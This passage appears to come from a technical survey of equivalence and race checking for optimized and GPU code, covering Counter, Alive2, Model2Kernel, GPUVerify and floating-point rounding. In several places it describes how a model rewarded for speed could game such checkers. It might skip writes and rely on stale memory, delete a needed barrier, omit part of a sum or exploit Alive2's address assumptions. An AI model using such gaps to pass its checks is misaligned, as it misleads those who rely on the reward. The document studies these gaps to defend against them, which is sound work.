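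Their tool, Counter, needs no test runs and treats such a group of paths as a single unit. It builds the matching one step at a time. Whenever the solver refutes a guessed equation, it returns concrete values for the variables of both programs. Counter runs these values through each partial matching and discards the matching if the two programs take incompatible paths or their memories no longer agree. It then continues with the matching that relates the most variables. A search without this guidance ran out of time or memory on 39 of the 219 program pairs that Counter proved equivalent.

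Counter limits how many reference iterations a single step may cover. For the array sum, the limit must be at least 7, because Counter treats the last wide iteration and up to three remaining elements as one step. This limit is much less dangerous than the one in Alive2, because if it is too low, Counter finds no proof but never ignores later iterations.

Gupta and colleagues tested Counter on the optimized output of GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler ICC:

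| Programs | Pairs proved |
|---|---|
| The 28 functions used by Churchill and colleagues | 80 of 84 |
| Other vectorized functions from the same collection | 85 of 118 |
| Loop patterns, many with several or nested loops | 54 of 54 |

The last row excludes patterns in which the compiler reordered an unbounded number of memory writes. The average proof time ranged from 15 seconds to 64 minutes, depending on the compiler and the set of programs. Proofs were slowest on average for loops that handle eight elements at a time.

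More recent work often lets a person or a language model supply part of the proof. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) proves fast routines from the s2n-bignum library equivalent to versions that are easier to verify. For each pair, someone must define by hand when two inputs or two outputs count as equal. *Forall-Exists Relational Verification by Filtering to Forall-Forall* (2025) includes a notation for pairing two loops, with explicit conditions for how they line up. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) compares two versions of a program by using language models to infer partial contracts, which describe some of what a piece of code requires and guarantees.

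Equivalence checking can still be fully automated when the two pieces of code are already similar. *Fast, Fine-Grained Equivalence Checking for Neural Decompilers* (2025) presents CodeAlign, which compares functions reconstructed from machine code with the originals. It starts from matching parameters and constants, then uses each pair of values it has proved equal to prove that other pairs are equal.

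### Optimizations that defeat the matching

Churchill's tool and Counter can handle many optimizations that keep the work in roughly the same order. These include vectorization, unrolling, moving a constant calculation out of a loop, and peeling, which handles the first or last few iterations separately. Counter can also split a loop's range into two consecutive loops. Both tools fail when the candidate reorders an unlimited number of memory writes. Four common optimizations can do this:

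- Interchange swaps an inner and an outer loop.
- Tiling processes a large array in small blocks, so that the data stay in fast memory.
- Fusion merges two loops into one.
- Fission splits the body of one loop into two loops.

Suppose the reference fills a table of n rows and n columns row by row, and the candidate fills it column by column. After the reference has finished the first row and the candidate the first column, each has written n cells, but only the corner cell is common to both, so the two memories can differ in 2n − 2 places. Churchill's tool can express only that the memories are equal except at a fixed list of addresses, and no fixed list is long enough for every n. The memories agree again at the end, but a single step from start to end would contain both loops in full. A relation for this example has to specify which cells each program has filled so far, using statements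 of the form "for all rows and columns". Churchill and colleagues suggest adding such statements, though they would make the formulas harder to solve.

A changed data layout causes a similar problem. If the candidate stores a temporary table transposed, the value at row r and column c in the reference is at row c and column r in the candidate. The programs may do the same work in the same order, yet their memories differ at almost every address. The relation must map each address in one layout to the corresponding address in the other.

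Matching loop iterations can fail even for programs without arrays. Churchill and colleagues give an example in which the reference uses two nested loops to add 1 to a counter n × m times, and the candidate adds m to it n times. Each candidate iteration corresponds to m reference iterations, so matching a fixed number of iterations can't work for every m. Their tool can prove the programs equal if m is limited to a few known values. Otherwise, it would first have to prove what the inner loop computes.

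These cases are common in aggressively optimized code. ICC vectorized 60 of the functions in the second row of the table, twice as many as LLVM. Counter failed on 22 of those 60, 20 of them because of reordering and similar changes rather than solver timeouts. Tiling is also standard in fast matrix multiplication, so a speed reward that relied on such a checker would leave many of the best candidates unrewarded.

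Specialized checkers can handle interchange, tiling and fusion if the programs are affine. In an affine program, every loop bound and array position is a sum of constant multiples of loop counters and sizes, plus a constant. The position 2i + j + 1 qualifies, but one read from another array does not. A checker can then calculate which iteration writes each element and which iterations read it, so it can compare the two programs without aligning their loops step by step.

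## Memory: aliasing, hidden inputs and stray writes

In loop-free integer code, a variable changes only when an instruction assigns to it by name. A memory location may have several names, because two pointers can hold the same address (aliasing). A checker can accept a wrong program if it ignores aliasing, but it may never finish if it allows for every possible overlap.

### Memory as an array

An SMT solver represents memory as an array that maps each address to a value. The function read(M, p) gives the value at address p in memory M. The function write(M, p, v) gives a copy of M in which address p holds v. A store instruction therefore defines a new array, just as an assignment defines a new variable. Brummayer and Biere (2009), in *Lemmas on Demand for the Extensional Theory of Arrays*, credit John McCarthy with the rule that connects the two functions:

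```
read(write(M, p, v), q) = v             if p = q
read(write(M, p, v), q) = read(M, q)    if p ≠ q
```

A read after a write returns the written value if the addresses match, and otherwise the value already stored at the read address. If both addresses are known numbers, the checker can select the right case immediately. If not, the solver has to handle both cases.

Suppose a candidate replaces two additions with one:

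```
Reference                 Candidate
a[0] = a[0] + b[0]        a[0] = a[0] + 2 * b[0]
a[0] = a[0] + b[0]
```

Let p be the address of a[0] and q the address of b[0], and let x and y be the values there at the start. The reference's first line writes x + y to p. Its second line reads b[0] again, so the rule gives two cases:

- If p ≠ q, b[0] is still y. Both programs end with x + 2y in a[0].
- If p = q, then x = y, and the first line has already changed b[0] to 2x. The reference ends with 4x and the candidate with 3x. If the location holds 1 at the start, the results are 4 and 3.

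The solver returns the second case as a counterexample. A test that always allocates a and b separately would never find it, whatever the input values.

### How the cases multiply

Three pointers can coincide in five ways: all different, all equal, or any one of the three pairs equal. The number rises steeply with more pointers:

| Pointers | Pairs to compare | Ways to coincide |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
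| 5 | 10 | 52 |
| 10 | 45 | 115,975 |

The last column contains Bell numbers, which count the ways to divide a set into groups (OEIS's *Bell or exponential numbers* lists more). These counts assume that all accesses are the same size and that any two either coincide or do not overlap. Real programs can have more cases, since an 8-byte write may cover two 4-byte numbers.

A solver does not always have to consider every address comparison. Brummayer and Biere's method first replaces every read with an unrestricted variable. If this looser formula has no solution, the programs are equivalent. If it has one, the method checks that solution for a violation of the array rules, such as two reads of the same address that return different values. It then adds a condition that rules out the violation and tries again. Comparisons that don't affect the result may never enter the formula, but the search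 can still be long when the result depends on many of them.

### Assumptions that rule out overlap

Most checkers remove cases by assuming that certain pointers never coincide. Sometimes the programmer has promised this. He, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Model2Kernel*, discuss a kernel from vLLM, a popular system for running language models. Leaving out the details, it does the following to each row of two tensors:

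```
residual = input + residual
input    = normalize(residual) * weight
```

The code marks all three pointers with `__restrict__`, which promises that the kernel will not use one pointer to access data that it changes through another. Under this promise, a candidate may calculate both results before writing them in the opposite order. But if a caller passes the same tensor as `input` and `residual`, the original leaves the normalized values in it, and the candidate leaves the sums. The equivalence proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover this call.

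*Conditionally correct superoptimization* (Sharma, 2015) calls optimized code "conditionally correct" if it is equivalent to the original only under certain preconditions. When the precondition is that arrays don't overlap, a compiler can add a run-time test that compares their addresses and switches to slower code if they do. Without such a test, the caller must make sure that the precondition holds.

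When addresses are fixed, the checker can compare them as plain numbers and has no aliasing cases to consider. The GPU checker of Driscoll and colleagues relies on fixed addresses, so its proofs apply only to the memory layout it was given. They do not cover a tensor of the same shape whose rows are stored farther apart.

### Alive2's memory model

Alive2, the checker for LLVM optimizations, divides memory into separate blocks, as Lee, Kim and colleagues describe in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM’s Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation*. Each global variable, local variable stored in memory and call to `malloc` gets its own block. A pointer consists of a block number and an offset within the block. Pointer arithmetic changes only the offset, and an access outside the block is undefined behavior, so a pointer into one block can never validly access another.

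In their example, a function f receives a pointer p and calls another function, g:

```
q = address of a new 4-byte block
write 42 at q
r = g(p + 1)
write 37 at r
return the value at q
```

LLVM removes q and makes f return the constant 42. If pointers were just numbers, this could be wrong, because g might happen to return the address of q, and f would then return 37. In the block model, f has not passed q to any other code, so r cannot point to q's block, and Alive2 can prove the optimization correct.

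Alive2 uses a separate array for each block, so a write affects only the blocks that its pointer may refer to. In five real programs, Lee and colleagues found that half of the pointers could refer to only one block, and about 80% to at most three, while a typical function had between 7 and 13 blocks. Alive2 therefore rules out most possible overlaps before the solver starts.

The model helped the team find 21 new bugs in LLVM's memory optimizations, but many checks still failed to finish. The five programs produced about 24,000 pairs, each consisting of a function before and after an optimization. More than half of the pairs used features that Alive2 did not support. With a one-minute solver limit, Alive2 proved about 5,100 of the others correct and ran out of time on about 5,800, even though the team unrolled each loop only once. The model also excludes conversions from integers to pointers,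 as well as atomic memory operations, which many GPU kernels need.

Some of Alive2's simplifications are safe only if nobody tries to exploit them. For example, it places all of a function's own blocks in the upper half of the address space and all others in the lower half, so it could accept code that returns a wrong answer whenever a local variable lies in the lower half. Lee and colleagues consider this acceptable because they assume the compiler is not malicious. That assumption is weaker for a model rewarded for speed, which could learn to exploit such a gap.

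### What the specification must cover

A kernel can read memory outside its named inputs and write memory outside its named output, so a correct specification must cover all of memory. For every initial memory that the set of valid inputs V allows, both programs must leave the same value at every address that later code may read. Temporary storage that later code never reads can differ. Brummayer and Biere's array theory can express this condition directly, because two arrays are equal exactly when they agree at every address. The solver then looks for an initial memory and an address at which the final contents differ.

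The earlier content of memory is a hidden input. A candidate that adds its results to `out` without first setting `out` to zero works if the memory happens to contain zeros, so a checker that assumes zeros would accept it. If a test runs the reference first and then frees its result, the candidate's output tensor may occupy the same memory, with the correct answers still in it. A candidate that writes nothing would then pass the test and run very fast. A checker that treats the old content as unknown rejects both candidates.

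Old content also matters where the reference writes nothing. If the reference updates only some rows of a table, the other rows must keep their values, so a candidate that sets them to zero is wrong.

The vLLM kernel shows why the checker must compare every location that either program writes. The kernel returns no value and writes its results to both `input` and `residual`. To save time, a candidate could keep the sums in the threads' private variables and never store them in `residual`. A checker that compared only `input` would accept this, even though the next layer of the model needs the sums. Comparing both tensors would still miss a candidate that writes past the end of one and overwrites other data.

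Alive2 compares the final memory as well as the return value, so it can catch mistakes such as one of the 21 LLVM bugs, in which the optimized code copied 32 bits where the original copied 64. It also lets most existing memory start with almost any content and treats newly allocated memory as poison, so it detects results that depend on uninitialized data. These precautions matter for GPU code too, since checkers have found uninitialized reads and out-of-bounds accesses in published GPU libraries.

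### Addresses that depend on data

In many kernels, the input data determine which addresses the kernel accesses. A gather reads from positions listed in another array, as in out[i] = x[idx[i]]. A scatter writes to such positions, as in out[idx[i]] = x[i]. Systems that run language models often use a paged cache, which stores data about earlier tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) in pages that may lie anywhere in memory. A table records where each page is, and the kernel has to read the table before it can calculate an address.

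A gather is easier to check than a scatter if its output does not overlap the arrays that the kernel reads. Repeated positions are then harmless, and if both programs read x at idx[i], the solver only needs the rule that equal addresses give equal values. In a scatter, repeated positions can make the result depend on the order of the writes. Suppose x contains 5 and 7, and both entries of idx are 0. A program that goes through the elements in order leaves 7 in out[0], and one that goes backwards leaves 5. The two orders are equivalent if V requires all entries of idx to be different. Without that requirement, ten unknown positions can again coincide in 115,975 ways. On a GPU, repeated positions can also cause a data race.

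Both operations also need every position to lie inside the array. The kernel's code often doesn't guarantee this, because the surrounding system prepares the positions. A checker that allows arbitrary positions will report errors that never occur in practice, while one that assumes valid positions will miss any mistake in how the system prepares them.

### Taking the constraints from a running model

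Model2Kernel, a system by He and colleagues, obtains many of these conditions by running the model that calls the kernel. It checks the memory safety of a single CUDA kernel rather than comparing two programs, and looks for out-of-bounds accesses, integer overflows, data races and null pointers.

HFProbe runs the model's Python code without a GPU. It replaces each kernel with a substitute that records the arguments and, where the kernel would return a tensor, returns one filled with zeros. It runs the code with nine combinations of batch size (the number of texts processed together) and text length. By comparing the runs, it infers which tensor dimensions the model fixes, which grow with the number of tokens, and which are always equal. For integer tensors, it also records the smallest and largest values, because a kernel may use the tensor's values as positions. To reach kernels that the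 model doesn't normally call, HFProbe changes the settings of the model and of the system that runs it, partly using a language model.

The second part, cuKLEE, executes the kernel symbolically under these constraints. It treats each tensor as a separate region whose address and size may be unknown. This avoids a problem in KLEE, the older tool it builds on. KLEE places all arrays in one continuous range of addresses, so an array of unknown size makes the addresses of all later arrays unknown too. cuKLEE also uses variables for the thread and block numbers, so one symbolic execution can represent all threads. For each memory access, it uses the solver to check whether the address can fall outside the tensor, for inputs of up to 1,000 texts of a million tokens each.

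The vLLM kernel contains a bug of this kind. For a DeepSeek model, each token has 7,168 numbers, which the kernel processes in 896 groups of eight. Each token gets one block, and a thread finds its data by multiplying its block number by 896. With about 2.4 million tokens, for example 19 texts of 128,000 tokens each, the product exceeds the largest signed 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647. It wraps around, and the kernel accesses memory outside the tensor. An equivalence proof for a small fixed shape would not reveal this bug.

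He and colleagues applied Model2Kernel to 120 models and 173 kernels from vLLM, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and recent research papers. The tool found 353 previously unknown bugs and raised nine false alarms. Of the bugs, 328 were integer overflows and 25 were other out-of-bounds accesses. In 16 of those 25, the kernel used the contents of one tensor as positions in another without checking them properly. Unknown tensor contents also caused six of the false alarms, because HFProbe does not load the model's weights or calculate the kernels' real results.

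Without the constraints from HFProbe, cuKLEE raised 5,527 false alarms on the vLLM kernels. In one, it gave `input` 65,536 elements and `residual` eight, although the two always have the same shape. Running the models on real GPUs with at most 119 tokens revealed none of the 39 bugs that the full system found in vLLM.

Model2Kernel is good at finding bugs, but a kernel without a reported bug is not necessarily safe. The analysis reached its one-hour limit in 778 of 8,562 cases. When a loop divides work among threads, cuKLEE examines the loop body only once, and the constraints come from a few small runs. cuKLEE found 15 of 20 known vLLM bugs. It missed one because it assumes that a tensor's declared shape matches its layout in memory, and in that case the two differed. It also assumes that tensors are separate, so it cannot detect errors caused by a caller passing the same tensor twice.

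Constraints can also come from the program's code or from an explicit contract. SCuBA, the tool in *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (2026), reads array sizes and launch parameters from the code and works out when an access could be out of bounds. *KernelArmor* (2026) uses contracts that state what a kernel or library call requires. Every memory access needs valid bounds and a permission for that location.

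## Parallel threads: how GPUVerify proves the absence of races

The array model of memory works when the order of instructions is known, but GPU threads have no fixed order. Two threads with two instructions each can interleave in 6 ways. With ten instructions each, they can interleave in 184,756 ways, and with twenty, about 138 billion. Four threads with ten instructions each have about 4.7 × 10^21 possible interleavings, and a single launch may run millions of threads.

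A checker can ignore these orders only if they are all known to lead to the same result. GPUVerify, a tool from Imperial College London and Microsoft Research, can prove this for many kernels written in CUDA or in OpenCL, a similar language for GPUs from several makers. It analyses one kernel rather than comparing two programs, and tries to prove that the kernel has no data races and no barrier divergence, an error in which only some threads of a block reach a barrier. *GPUVerify* (Betts, Chong and colleagues, 2012) presented the first version of the tool.

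### Why one order is enough

If threads synchronize only at barriers, a race-free kernel gives the same result whatever order its threads run in. Between one barrier and the next, no thread writes to a location that another thread reads or writes. Each thread therefore sees only what was in memory at the first barrier and what it has written since. It does the same thing regardless of when the others run, so memory has the same contents when all threads reach the second barrier. The same argument then applies from each barrier to the next, until the end of the kernel.

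GPUVerify can therefore examine one convenient order, as long as it detects every race, and one order is enough for that too. If any order contains a race, timing makes no difference until the first two conflicting accesses, so the threads make the same two accesses in the convenient order. GPUVerify finds the conflict because it compares which locations the threads access between barriers, regardless of when they access them.

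The argument depends on threads synchronizing only through barriers. Donaldson, one of the tool's developers, recalls that this was true of almost all GPU kernels when the project started in 2011.

### Exact rules for races and barriers

A proof needs an exact definition of an error, but the manuals were vague about barriers inside loops. The 2012 GPUVerify paper describes a kernel in which four threads each reach the same barrier four times. Thread 0 does so by repeating an outer loop four times, and the other threads by repeating an inner loop four times. The kernel gave four different results on GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and ARM and on an Intel processor.

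Betts and colleagues therefore defined their own rules, which they call "synchronous, delayed visibility" semantics. The rules combine two assumptions, each of which is the worst case for one kind of error:

- **Synchronous.** All threads of a block execute the same instruction at the same time. If the block reaches a barrier while some of its threads are inactive, that is barrier divergence.
- **Delayed visibility.** Each thread works on its own copy of shared and global memory, and sees the writes of other threads only after the next barrier. A kernel cannot pass by relying on threads that happen to run in step.

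A kernel that has no errors under these rules also has none on hardware that runs threads in groups of 32 or 64, or one at a time, even though no real GPU behaves exactly this way.

Threads can execute the same instructions only if they never branch in different directions. GPUVerify removes the branches by predicated execution, in which every thread passes through both sides of an if-statement, and a condition determines which instructions take effect:

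```
Original                 Predicated
if (tid > 5)             p = (tid > 5)
    x = 0                if p holds:      x = 0
else                     if p is false:   x = 1
    x = 1
```

Here `tid` is the thread's number. All threads repeat a loop's body until the loop condition is false for every thread. A thread whose own condition is already false does nothing in the remaining iterations.

Next, GPUVerify adds instructions that log accesses to shared or global memory. A complete log would be hard for a solver to handle, so the log holds at most one read and one write for each array and thread. At every access, the program arbitrarily chooses whether to record it. The solver has to consider every possible series of choices, and if two accesses can conflict, at least one series records exactly those two.

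### From thousands of threads to two

The result is a sequential program, but it still contains the work of every thread. *The Design and Implementation of a Verification Technique for GPU Kernels* (Betts, Chong and colleagues, 2015) reports proof times for a kernel that sums an array. With each thread modeled separately, the proof exceeded the 30-minute limit at 128 threads. A formula with the quantifier "for all threads" would be short, but Z3 could not handle such formulas automatically.

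GPUVerify instead models only two threads, s and t, whose numbers can be any two different values in the valid range. Two threads are enough because a race always involves conflicting accesses by two threads, and barrier divergence always involves one active and one inactive thread. If the solver finds no error for arbitrary s and t, no pair of threads can cause one. The formula for the array sum was now the same size for any number of threads, and the proof time hardly changed.

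The other threads still matter, because they may write data that s and t read. GPUVerify over-approximates their effects, which means that it allows everything they could do and usually much more. It has two ways of doing this:

- Under the adversarial abstraction, every read from shared or global memory returns an arbitrary value.
- Under the equality abstraction, memory has arbitrary contents after each barrier, but s and t see the same contents.

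Threads may all read a flag from shared memory to decide whether to run another loop iteration that contains a barrier. Under the adversarial abstraction, s could read "continue" and t could read "stop", and GPUVerify would report a divergence that never happens. The equality abstraction avoids this false alarm but usually slows proofs, so GPUVerify applies it only to arrays whose contents may influence a branch. In the 2015 tests, 155 of 162 kernels needed only the adversarial abstraction.

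The 2015 paper proves that the reduction to two threads is sound, meaning that if the two-thread program has no errors, the kernel has none either. Any error in a real execution is caused by two threads. If we remove the other threads and, wherever the abstraction allows an arbitrary value, choose the one that was really in memory, we get an execution of the two-thread program with the same error. The team also entered its definitions into Isabelle, a proof assistant, and used it to check part of the proof. When an attempt to prove one lemma in Isabelle failed, the team discovered that the logs had to record which thread made each access.

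*Engineering a Static Verification Tool for GPU Kernels*, by Bardsley, Betts and colleagues, describes the software that implements this method. The compiler Clang translates the kernel into LLVM's intermediate language. GPUVerify then translates it into Boogie, a simple language designed for verification, and applies the steps above. The Boogie verifier turns the resulting program and its loop invariants into formulas for the solver Z3 or CVC4. GPUVerify models floating-point operations as uninterpreted functions. This rarely causes false alarms, because few kernels use floating-point results to calculate an address or choose a branch.

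### A race and its repair

Suppose n threads shift an array with n + 1 elements one place to the left:

```
A[tid] = A[tid + 1]
```

For threads s and t, the log can contain reads of A[s+1] and A[t+1] and writes to A[s] and A[t]. The kernel is race-free if three conditions hold whenever s ≠ t:

```
s ≠ t         the two writes go to different places
s ≠ t + 1     s does not write what t reads
t ≠ s + 1     t does not write what s reads
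```

The solver refutes the second condition with t = 0 and s = 1, because thread 1 writes to A[1] and thread 0 reads it. If the array initially contains 10, 20 and 30, the result is 20, 30, 30 when thread 0 goes first and 30, 30, 30 when thread 1 does.

A private variable and a barrier repair the kernel:

```
v = A[tid + 1]
barrier
A[tid] = v
```

Before the barrier, both threads only read. The barrier clears the log, and afterwards the threads only write, one to A[s] and the other to A[t]. These locations differ because s ≠ t, so the proof covers any number of threads in one block.

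The race returns if the array is in global memory and two blocks of 128 threads share the work, with `tid` numbered across both blocks. Thread 127 reads A[128] and thread 128 writes to it, but the barrier does not order these accesses because the threads are in different blocks. The 2012 version of GPUVerify checked only for races within a block. The 2015 version also finds races between blocks, because it keeps the log at barriers when s and t belong to different blocks.

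### Loops and the Houdini algorithm

A kernel with loops needs loop invariants, and these have to describe which locations each thread accesses. In the following loop, T threads set an array to zero:

```
for (i = tid; i < 256 * T; i = i + T)
    A[i] = 0
```

If T is 4, thread 1 writes to positions 1, 5, 9 and thread 3 writes to positions 3, 7, 11, and so on. Programmers like this pattern because neighboring threads access neighboring addresses at the same time, which is efficient on a GPU.

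The key invariant is that dividing i by T leaves the remainder `tid`, or i % T = tid. It holds at the start, where i = tid, and adding T to i does not change the remainder. A second invariant is that the position w of the write recorded in the log also satisfies w % T = tid. Two different threads s and t can therefore never write to the same position, because its remainder would have to be both s and t.

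GPU programmers can hardly be expected to write such invariants, so GPUVerify guesses them. Like Churchill's loop checker, it then uses Houdini to discard the guesses it cannot prove. Suppose it starts with four guesses for this loop:

- i % T = tid
- w % T = tid
- i = tid
- w = tid

All four guesses hold before the loop, where i equals `tid` and the log is empty. Houdini then assumes all four and examines one more iteration. The write goes to position i, which is assumed to equal `tid`, so w = tid holds in this round. But i grows by T, so i = tid fails and Houdini drops it. In the second round, i may be tid + T. A write to that position breaks w = tid, so Houdini drops that guess too. In the third round, the two remaining guesses pass, and they are the invariants the proof needs.

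Houdini always finds the largest set of guesses that it can prove together, and the number of solver calls grows only in proportion to the number of guesses. Wrong guesses only slow it down, but it can still discard a true guess if the proof depends on a fact that is not among the guesses. Without i % T = tid, for example, Houdini would discard w % T = tid.

The guesses come from rules that match common patterns in the code. One rule matches loops like the one above. Another covers kernels in which each thread works on its own contiguous piece of an array, and a third covers counters that double or halve in each iteration. The developers found these patterns by working out invariants for real kernels by hand. *Implementing and Evaluating Candidate-Based Invariant Generation* (Betts, Chong and colleagues, 2016) lists 19 rules.

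### How many kernels GPUVerify could verify

The team tested the tool on sample code from AMD, NVIDIA and Microsoft, on academic benchmarks, and on a commercial benchmark suite.

| Test | Kernels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Betts and colleagues, 2012 | 71 that the team had not studied before | 49 verified automatically, 48 of them within 10 seconds |
| Bardsley and colleagues, 2014 | 564 | 422 verified, 115 reports of possible errors, 27 timeouts after 10 minutes |
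| Betts and colleagues, 2015 | 162 | All verified after manual work, 132 within 10 seconds |
| Betts and colleagues, 2016 | 253 whose loops need invariants | 231 verified, some with manual help |

The 2012 test is the best measure of what the tool could do on its own, because the developers had tuned its rules on other kernels. Better guesses would have fixed 13 of the 22 failures. Five were due to missing conditions on the inputs. One of these kernels is race-free only if a + b ≥ a for two positive numbers, which is false when a 32-bit addition overflows. Another failure was a timeout on a loop-free fast Fourier transform, whose 576 lines grew to almost 10,000 in Boogie.

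For the 2015 test, the team wrote missing invariants by hand, improved the rules and changed some kernels, for example to remove races. The slowest proof took 1,643 seconds. In 2016, GPUVerify could not verify any of the 253 kernels without the guessed invariants. Some of the 231 successes also relied on invariants written by hand or generated by the compiler that had produced the kernel.

Many of the 2016 proofs also hold only under conditions on the kernel's parameters. About 61% of the kernels with loops needed such conditions, which the team often took from a single run of the surrounding program. For example, a kernel that transposes a matrix was verified only for a height of 8. The selection of kernels also favored GPUVerify. The 2012 test left out 19 kernels that use atomic operations or write to positions read from another array, and the 2016 test left out 40 whose control flow depends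 on array contents.

GPUVerify also found real bugs, including a race in an NVIDIA sample program that simulates bodies attracting one another. Several threads may share the calculation for one body. One thread adds up the partial results and stores the new position, but the others could then overwrite it with their incomplete results. NVIDIA confirmed that the race had caused wrong results and had taken a long time to find. The 2016 study lists further races in NVIDIA's samples and in three academic benchmark suites, along with two bugs in the compiler PPCG.

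The 2012 team also inserted a race or a barrier divergence into each of 40 kernels and compared GPUVerify with PUG, an earlier verifier that also models two threads. PUG was usually faster, but it accepted seven of the faulty kernels, while GPUVerify accepted none. PUG has built-in rules that replace common loops with invariants it assumes are correct, whereas GPUVerify proves each invariant or discards it.

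### False alarms when addresses depend on data

The two-thread reduction discards what the other threads have written, and some kernels are race-free only because of those values. Chong, Donaldson and colleagues (2013), in *Barrier Invariants*, give a small example:

```
A[tid] = f(tid)
barrier
B[A[tid]] = tid
```

The function f returns a different number for each thread, so all threads write to different places in B. But GPUVerify gives A arbitrary contents after the barrier, so A[s] and A[t] could both be 0, and the tool reports a false race on B[0]. The equality abstraction does not help, because it only requires A to have the same contents for s and t, and those contents can include the same number twice.

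Chong and colleagues solve this with barrier invariants, which state what must be true of memory at a barrier. Here the invariant is that A[x] ≠ A[y] for all different threads x and y. At the barrier, GPUVerify proves it for s and t, which is enough because they can be any two threads. After the barrier, memory may have any contents that satisfy the invariant, so the false alarm disappears. In this example, GPUVerify only has to assume the invariant for s and t. Larger kernels need it for a few more pairs, but the formula still needs no quantifier over all threads.

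A more realistic case is stream compaction, which copies selected elements of an array to the front of another. Suppose a kernel should keep A, C, D and G from the list A to H. For each element, it first counts the selected elements before it:

```
Element     A  B  C  D  E  F  G  H
Keep        1  0  1  1  0  0  1  0
Position    0  1  1  2  3  3  3  4
```

Each thread with a 1 then copies its element to the position below it. Two selected elements never share a position, because the count for the later one includes the earlier one. So to prove the absence of races, the tool has to prove that the parallel counting algorithm is correct. Chong and colleagues did this for three such algorithms, but had to write the barrier invariants by hand.

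The same difficulty affects FaialAA, a later race checker described in *Sound and Partially-Complete Static Analysis of Data-Races in GPU Programs* (Liew, Cogumbreiro and Lange, 2024). It treats a value read from an array as unknown, so its false alarms typically involve writes such as B[A[tid]] = tid. Its advantage is that it also checks whether an alarm depends on such unknown values. If it doesn't, and both threads are certain to reach the conflicting accesses, the race is real.

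### Warps and atomic operations

By default, GPUVerify assumes nothing about the order in which threads within a warp run, so it reports a race if a kernel leaves out barriers between them. An option makes it assume that the threads in a warp run in lockstep, which suits older kernels written for hardware that works this way. The default is safer for current NVIDIA GPUs.

Atomic operations are a more basic problem because they undermine the argument that checking one order is enough. An atomic addition reads a number, adds to it and stores the result in a single step that no other thread can interrupt. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared counter that starts at 0, and each uses the counter's old value as its position in an output array. They always get different positions, so there is no race, but the output still depends on the order because the thread that goes first gets position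 0.

GPUVerify has prototype support for atomic operations, based on a refinement of the adversarial abstraction. Betts and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that it does not cover kernels whose threads communicate in more intricate ways between barriers, where the memory rules of real GPUs also matter.

### Unpredictable invariants and solvers

Looking back in 2026, Donaldson describes the search for invariants as unpredictable. It often worked without help. When it failed, users got a race report that at first looked like a report of a real bug, and they had to work out whether the problem was in the kernel or the tool.

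Adding more rules helped with some kernels but slowed the tool down. In the 2016 study, the full set of rules increased the total time for all kernels from 233 to 346 minutes, and Houdini accounted for 74% of the tool's running time. One kernel that had verified within 10 minutes without any guesses did not finish within 30 minutes with them.

The solvers' running times were just as hard to predict. Donaldson recalls that switching between Z3 and CVC4 could change them dramatically, and that simplifying a program sometimes made its proof much slower. In the 2015 tests, one kernel took 3.4 times as long when GPUVerify checked only for races within blocks, although this left less to prove. The slowdown disappeared with CVC4.

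Donaldson concludes that GPUVerify scaled well enough to handle most benchmark kernels. He attributes this to the two-thread abstraction, which suits this particular problem, rather than to a general advance in verification. He thinks the tool was limited by unpredictable invariant inference and solvers, not by the size of the kernels. That unpredictability would also matter for a speed reward, since two equally correct kernels could get different verdicts for reasons unrelated to their quality.

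### Race freedom is not equivalence

A race-free kernel can compute the wrong function. If every thread writes 0 to its own position in the output, the kernel has no races and no barrier divergence, whatever the reference computes. GPUVerify does not compare the kernel with a reference, so it cannot detect this kind of error.

Race freedom is still useful for proving equivalence. If both kernels are race-free and synchronize only at barriers, each produces only one result for a given input. An equivalence checker can then run each kernel symbolically in one order and compare the results. If the candidate had a race, another order might give a different result, and an "equivalent" verdict could be wrong. Driscoll and colleagues' checker therefore includes its own race check.

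The two-thread reduction cannot make this comparison. In the softmax kernel, each thread adds up 128 exponentials, 127 of them written by other threads. After the barrier, GPUVerify treats all of these numbers as arbitrary. It can prove that thread t writes only to position t of the output, but not what value it writes there. An equivalence checker must track the values every thread contributes.

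Under a reward for speed, one tempting shortcut is to delete a barrier that the kernel needs. A race check would catch this, but a kernel that left out half of a sum could pass the check and still be rewarded.

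## Floating point: which notion of equality to prove

Two correct, race-free kernels often return slightly different results for the same input. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after almost every operation, so the result depends on which operations a kernel performs and in what order. A checker therefore needs a definition of "equal" that accepts harmless rounding differences but rejects real mistakes.

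### Why the order of additions matters

A 32-bit float has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but just above that only every second one. The number 2^24 + 1 lies exactly halfway between two floats. The usual rule for ties chooses the one whose last digit is 0, which here is 2^24. The sum of three numbers can therefore depend on how a program groups them:

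```
(2^24 + 1) + 1    2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, and so does the next sum: 2^24
2^24 + (1 + 1)    1 + 1 is exactly 2, and the sum needs no rounding: 2^24 + 2
```

Floating-point addition is not associative. These two results differ by only one part in eight million, but the gap can be much larger when big numbers cancel. For example, (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 gives 0, while (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 gives 1.

A simple reference adds eight numbers from left to right, which takes seven additions in a row. A GPU kernel can add several pairs at once and finish in three steps:

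```
Serial      ((((((t0 + t1) + t2) + t3) + t4) + t5) + t6) + t7
Parallel    ((t0 + t1) + (t2 + t3)) + ((t4 + t5) + (t6 + t7))
```

Matrix products, softmax and attention all contain long sums, and dividing a sum among threads changes how its terms are grouped. As Driscoll and colleagues point out, optimized kernels therefore almost never match their references bit for bit.

### Requiring the same bits or the same operations

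The strictest definition follows IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, and requires both programs to return the same bits, though it still leaves some choices open. An undefined operation such as 0/0 returns NaN ("not a number"), which is not equal to itself in C, so a checker has to compare the bits directly. The standard also has a negative zero, and adding 0 to it gives positive zero, so a compiler cannot always replace x + 0 with x.

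A solver can reason about IEEE arithmetic by turning each operation into true-or-false formulas, but this is slow. In *Symbolic Crosschecking of Data-Parallel Floating-Point Code* (2014), Collingbourne, Cadar and Kelly used such a solver to compare ordinary routines from the image-processing library OpenCV with versions that use vector instructions. Some comparisons exceeded the one-hour limit, and one took over 46 minutes for small images alone. Even with a faster solver, exact IEEE equality would be unsuitable for GPU kernels, because the solver would still correctly report that the serial and parallel sums differ.

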